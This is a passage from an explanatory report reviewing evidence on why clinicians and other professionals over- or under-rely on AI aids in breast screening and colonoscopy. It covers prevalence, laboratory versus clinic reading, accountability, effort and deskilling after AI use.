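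A Swedish study shows that a high share of cancers can also reverse an AI's overall effect. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected 379 mammograms from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and 379 from women who remained healthy. Two of three study radiologists read each mammogram, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. If either flagged a mammogram, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. The researchers also had the decisions other radiologists made when the women were originally screened between 2010 and 2013.

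| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women not flagged | Cancers recalled after discussion | Healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 64% | 96% | 61% | 98% |
| Test without AI | 84% | 67% | 81% | 67% |
| Test with AI | 78% | 85% | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | – | – |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the test readers gradually realized that many of the women had cancer and, without meaning to, became quicker to flag. But the AI's threshold matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and seeing its output moved the test readers back toward normal. They switched 168 times from flagging a woman to clearing her, and about two thirds of those changes were right. They switched from clearing to flagging only six times.

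The AI reduced cancer detection in this test because the readers flagged many more women than the AI did. In the original screening, radiologists had flagged fewer of the cancers than the AI (64% against 69%) while clearing the same share of healthy women. If the AI had moved those radiologists toward its own decisions, they would probably have found more cancers overall, although they would still have dismissed some that the AI missed. The same AI could therefore lower detection in a test and raise it in a clinic, with the same mammograms and the same amount of reliance. This may partly explain why the large European screening studies found more cancers with AI.

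The study also gives a rough check on the British result. With the AI, readers lost 39 cancers that they had found without it and gained 16. The AI missed 118 cancers. Even if all 39 lost cancers were among these, that would be a loss of 33%, much like the 32-point fall among the British readers. At this AI's miss rate of 31%, the forecast above would rise from 0.19 extra missed cancers per 1,000 women to about 0.6, more than half of PRAIM's gain. (The miss rate includes cancers that doctors diagnosed up to two years later, some of which may not have been visible on the mammogram.)

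However, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not vary prevalence alone. Different people did the original screening, and they knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms. The test readers did not have this information or the women's earlier mammograms, and may have been more inclined to flag cases as a result.

Overreliance does not seem to disappear when cancers are rare. Kunar and colleagues asked untrained volunteers to look for rare cancers with a simulated detection aid. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the aid marked the right place, but missed many when it did not. A second reader may not solve the problem of rarity. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labeled images missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. When 10% of images contained a target, individuals in one of the studies missed more than half, so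 combining several people's judgments raised the miss rate.

### Knowing that it is a test

Radiologists may also read differently when they know someone is scoring them. Two studies examined this by giving radiologists mammograms they had already read at work.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), David Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to rate mammograms they had personally read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. The researchers then compared these ratings with the original decisions about whether to recall the women. The radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory.

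Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave each of ten Australian screen readers 200 of their own past cases. Five read their cases twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, with the women's earlier mammograms available both times. The other five read theirs in a laboratory without the earlier mammograms. Soh and colleagues measured how well the new decisions agreed with the original ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

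| Test conditions | Agreement with original decisions |
|---|---|
| Usual clinic, with earlier mammograms | 0.72 |
| Laboratory, with earlier mammograms | 0.73 |
| Laboratory, without earlier mammograms | 0.69 |

Even when five other readers took the same laboratory test twice, their agreement with themselves was 0.77. Being tested therefore seems to have made little difference to the group's decisions, though some individuals were less consistent.

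Where performance changed in the Australian study, it was better in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found. Soh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the radiologists in Gur's study had computer-aided detection (CAD) in the clinic but not in the laboratory. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy from CAD in American clinics.

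Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could also explain some of the difference. They designed each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed the reader's original sensitivity at about 50%. A reader who normally catches well over half of cancers would probably do better on a second attempt, wherever it took place.

The two studies provide some evidence about whether being tested changes a radiologist's overall performance. Neither tested how people respond to AI advice, so they provide no evidence about whether being tested makes a radiologist more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. A hospital could fill this gap by inserting old mammograms with wrong AI results into radiologists' normal work and showing the same mammograms to the same radiologists in a laboratory. Inserting them seems feasible, since none of the radiologists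 in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognizing an inserted mammogram.

### Stakes and blame

If people make mistakes in experiments because nothing is at stake, holding them accountable should reduce those mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors in a laboratory task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also tested accountability as a remedy, with two groups of participants. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability when people work with automation.

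Accountability was less effective with professional pilots. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable during simulated flights, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, telling other pilots that they are accountable would not make them more careful. Paying participants for accuracy also did not significantly change the AI's effect in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

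Accountability could also make people reject good advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who expect more scrutiny analyze advice more critically and so pay more attention to an adviser's imperfections. Since people tend to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes, they might then give too little weight to an algorithm that is accurate but not perfect.

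Liability is often described as a reason to agree with an AI. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, makes this argument in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Experts could see agreement as less risky if they might have to defend overruling an AI after a mistake. Del Gaizo and colleagues found the same worry among some of the radiologists they surveyed.

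But overriding the AI is sometimes safer for the person using it. Suppose an AI clears a scan and the radiologist still has doubts. A patient is unlikely to sue if the radiologist orders an unnecessary test, but has a much better reason to sue if the AI and the radiologist both miss a cancer. Fear of blame should therefore push people toward the more cautious decision, whether or not the AI recommends it, so they would accept more of its false alarms and fewer of its false reassurances.

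Several field results fit this pattern. Radiologists using the pulmonary embolism software rejected fewer of its positive results over time but kept diagnosing clots on scans it had cleared. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected risk scores that were too low much more often than scores that were too high. Judges facing reelection became more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Endoscopists who use AI to find bowel polyps also remove about 11% to 39% more polyps that could not have become cancerous, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026).

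This could also explain the opposite pattern in the mammography experiments, where readers coped worse with an AI's misses than with its false alarms. Nobody would hold those readers responsible for a missed cancer. However, none of these field studies measured fear of blame, and each result has other possible explanations. For example, an endoscopist might remove a harmless polyp simply because the AI made it easier to see.

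### Choice and effort

In most experiments, the aid's advice appears on the screen whether or not the participant wants it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared marks that appeared automatically on a mammogram with marks that participants could choose to see, and few chose to see them. Similarly, in the field, emergency doctors' use of the language-model aid SHAKED fell by more than half in four weeks, and the median radiologist checked the AI's image for only a minority of pulmonary embolism alerts.

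Letting people choose when to consult an aid should reduce overreliance, because they can't follow advice they never see. But they also miss advice that would have helped. Whether the choice helps overall depends on which cases they consult the aid for. A doctor who consults it only when unsure will get more help from it, but is also less likely to recognize a wrong answer.

In a second experiment, Kunar had some participants search the mammogram before the marks appeared. They missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. This result is more encouraging than that of Pesapane and colleagues, who found that radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they gave their own opinion first. But Kunar measured overall misses, so the benefit could have come from better use of correct marks as well as better resistance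 to wrong ones.

Workload is harder to study because it can either increase or decrease reliance on AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that a countdown increased pathologists' reliance on AI estimates, but they describe earlier results on time pressure as inconsistent and suggest that its effect depends on the task or context.

One reason may be that following an aid saves effort in some workplaces and takes extra effort in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. People with more favorable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

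Busy people may tend to choose whatever takes the least work. This could help explain why Polish employment counselors hardly ever changed the computer's classification, which required typing a justification, and why doctors in Seoul usually overrode medication alerts, which they could do by leaving the order as it was.

This comparison is only suggestive because most of the alerts in Seoul were wrong, so doctors had good reason to ignore them regardless of the effort involved. The Kenyan clinics come closer to a test because managers replaced an optional button with automatic alerts, but they made other changes around the same time. A hospital could test the effect of effort properly by randomly varying whether doctors must give a reason for overriding an alert.

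### What people know that the aid doesn't

People at work often have information that experiments leave out, such as an earlier scan or a conversation with the patient. Soh and colleagues found that readers' ratings differed more from their original ones when the readers couldn't see earlier mammograms. Tests that leave out these mammograms therefore imitate clinical work less closely, but the study can't show whether having them protects readers against wrong AI advice.

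The best field evidence of such protection comes from the child-welfare hotline, where the phone call and the county's records probably helped staff overrule many of the scores that were too low.

Bail judges also had information that their software lacked, but most of them would have done better by following its recommendations, so having more information is evidently not enough. The hotline staff's information bore directly on the software's mistake, because the fault had erased some of the family history that staff could still read. A judge may notice many things about a defendant that don't help predict whether the defendant will return to court. The hotline study also focused on scores that a fault had made wrong, so staff had more errors to correct than they would have had with working software.

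A justified override can also look like underreliance to a later reviewer if the person who made it didn't record what they knew, as may have happened with some of the rejected alerts in Kenya.

### Months of use

Someone who uses an aid every day can learn where it fails, but can also stop checking because it usually works. Users came to reject the pulmonary embolism software's positive results less often, which is compatible with both.

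Experiments have not shown that experience with AI protects people from overrelying on it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports the accuracy of clinicians' treatment decisions in cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy was 61% without the AI's advice and 52% with it among clinicians who had used AI before, compared with 64% and 52% among those who had not. These estimates are very imprecise, and clinicians may not learn how this AI fails from using a different one.

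#### Endoscopists on days without AI

Long use might also weaken people's ability to work without the aid. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centers in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date, which let the researchers study how doctors worked without it.

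The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

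The later patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for sex and age barely changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly used the AI became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that doctors may instead have been rushed or tired, because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. Colonoscopies increased mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting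 lists. The patients may therefore also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

The results from days with AI give some support to these explanations. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies on those days, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomized trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so if only unaided skill had declined, we would expect detection with AI to be well above its old level. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

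Budzyń and colleagues argue instead that doctors in the control groups of the earlier trials may also have become worse at working without AI, so the trials could have exaggerated AI's benefit. Both explanations could be partly right.

Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, and the drop among the men could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women's skills so much more. With so few doctors, a handful of individuals may account for most of the result.

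van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the study, distinguish automation bias from a slower change that they call "skill reallocation". Doctors practice a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommend regular practice without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better studies must now determine whether the effect is genuine.

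#### A larger study found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study in Norway, found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

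| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. When researchers measured unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

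The studies also differed in what they counted. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, but the Norwegians left out polyps smaller than 5 millimeters. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, was almost the same before and after the AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). Regular use of AI may therefore have made doctors overlook mainly small growths. But advanced adenomas are too rare for this comparison to rule out a substantial drop in their detection.

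The Norwegian and Polish results are less contradictory than they first appear, because a modest loss of skill would be compatible with both. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was introduced were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

If long use of an AI reduces people's skill, experiments could understate the harm, because they compare people's performance with the AI to what the same people can do alone. Suppose that, of the cancers an AI misses, a new user would find 70% working alone and 40% with the AI. An experiment would record a 30-point loss. If years of use lowered the unaided rate to 50% and left the aided rate at 40%, the same experiment would record a 10-point loss. Overreliance would seem to have fallen, although the user would miss as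 many cancers with the AI as before and more without it.

### Direct tests and inferences

| Feature | What researchers have tested directly | What rests on comparing unlike studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rare AI mistakes | Nothing that separates error rate from other differences, but fewer mistakes necessarily mean fewer chances to follow one | Whether people follow a larger share of rare mistakes |
| Rare disease | The same cancers in a clinic and a laboratory; rare cancers with a simulated aid and untrained volunteers | Whether rarity changes how professionals respond to AI |
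| Being tested | The same readers and mammograms in both settings, with conflicting results | Any effect on reliance |
| Accountability | Fewer errors in one laboratory task, no significant effect on pilots | Whether liability favors the cautious choice |
| Choice and effort | Low use of optional marks; fewer corrections when correcting takes work | Whether effort explains differences between workplaces |
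| Extra information | Withholding earlier mammograms changes test readings | Whether it protects people from wrong advice |
| Long use | Unaided colonoscopy before and after AI, with conflicting results | Whether people learn an aid's weaknesses or stop checking |

The most secure explanation for why overreliance is hard to see in screening results is that the AI rarely makes mistakes. This explanation follows from arithmetic and doesn't require people to behave differently than they do in the lab. It can't explain why doctors reject most medication alerts, because those alerts are usually wrong.

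Researchers can't tell how much each feature contributed to the gap between the British experiment and PRAIM, because the two studies differed in nearly all of them. PRAIM's radiologists saw fewer cancers and fewer AI mistakes, treated real patients, could choose when to use the software, and received a prompt when they cleared a very suspicious mammogram. To measure the effect of one feature, a screening program would have to vary it while keeping the others the same, for instance by randomly assigning radiologists to see the "normal" tag either before or after they read a mammogram.
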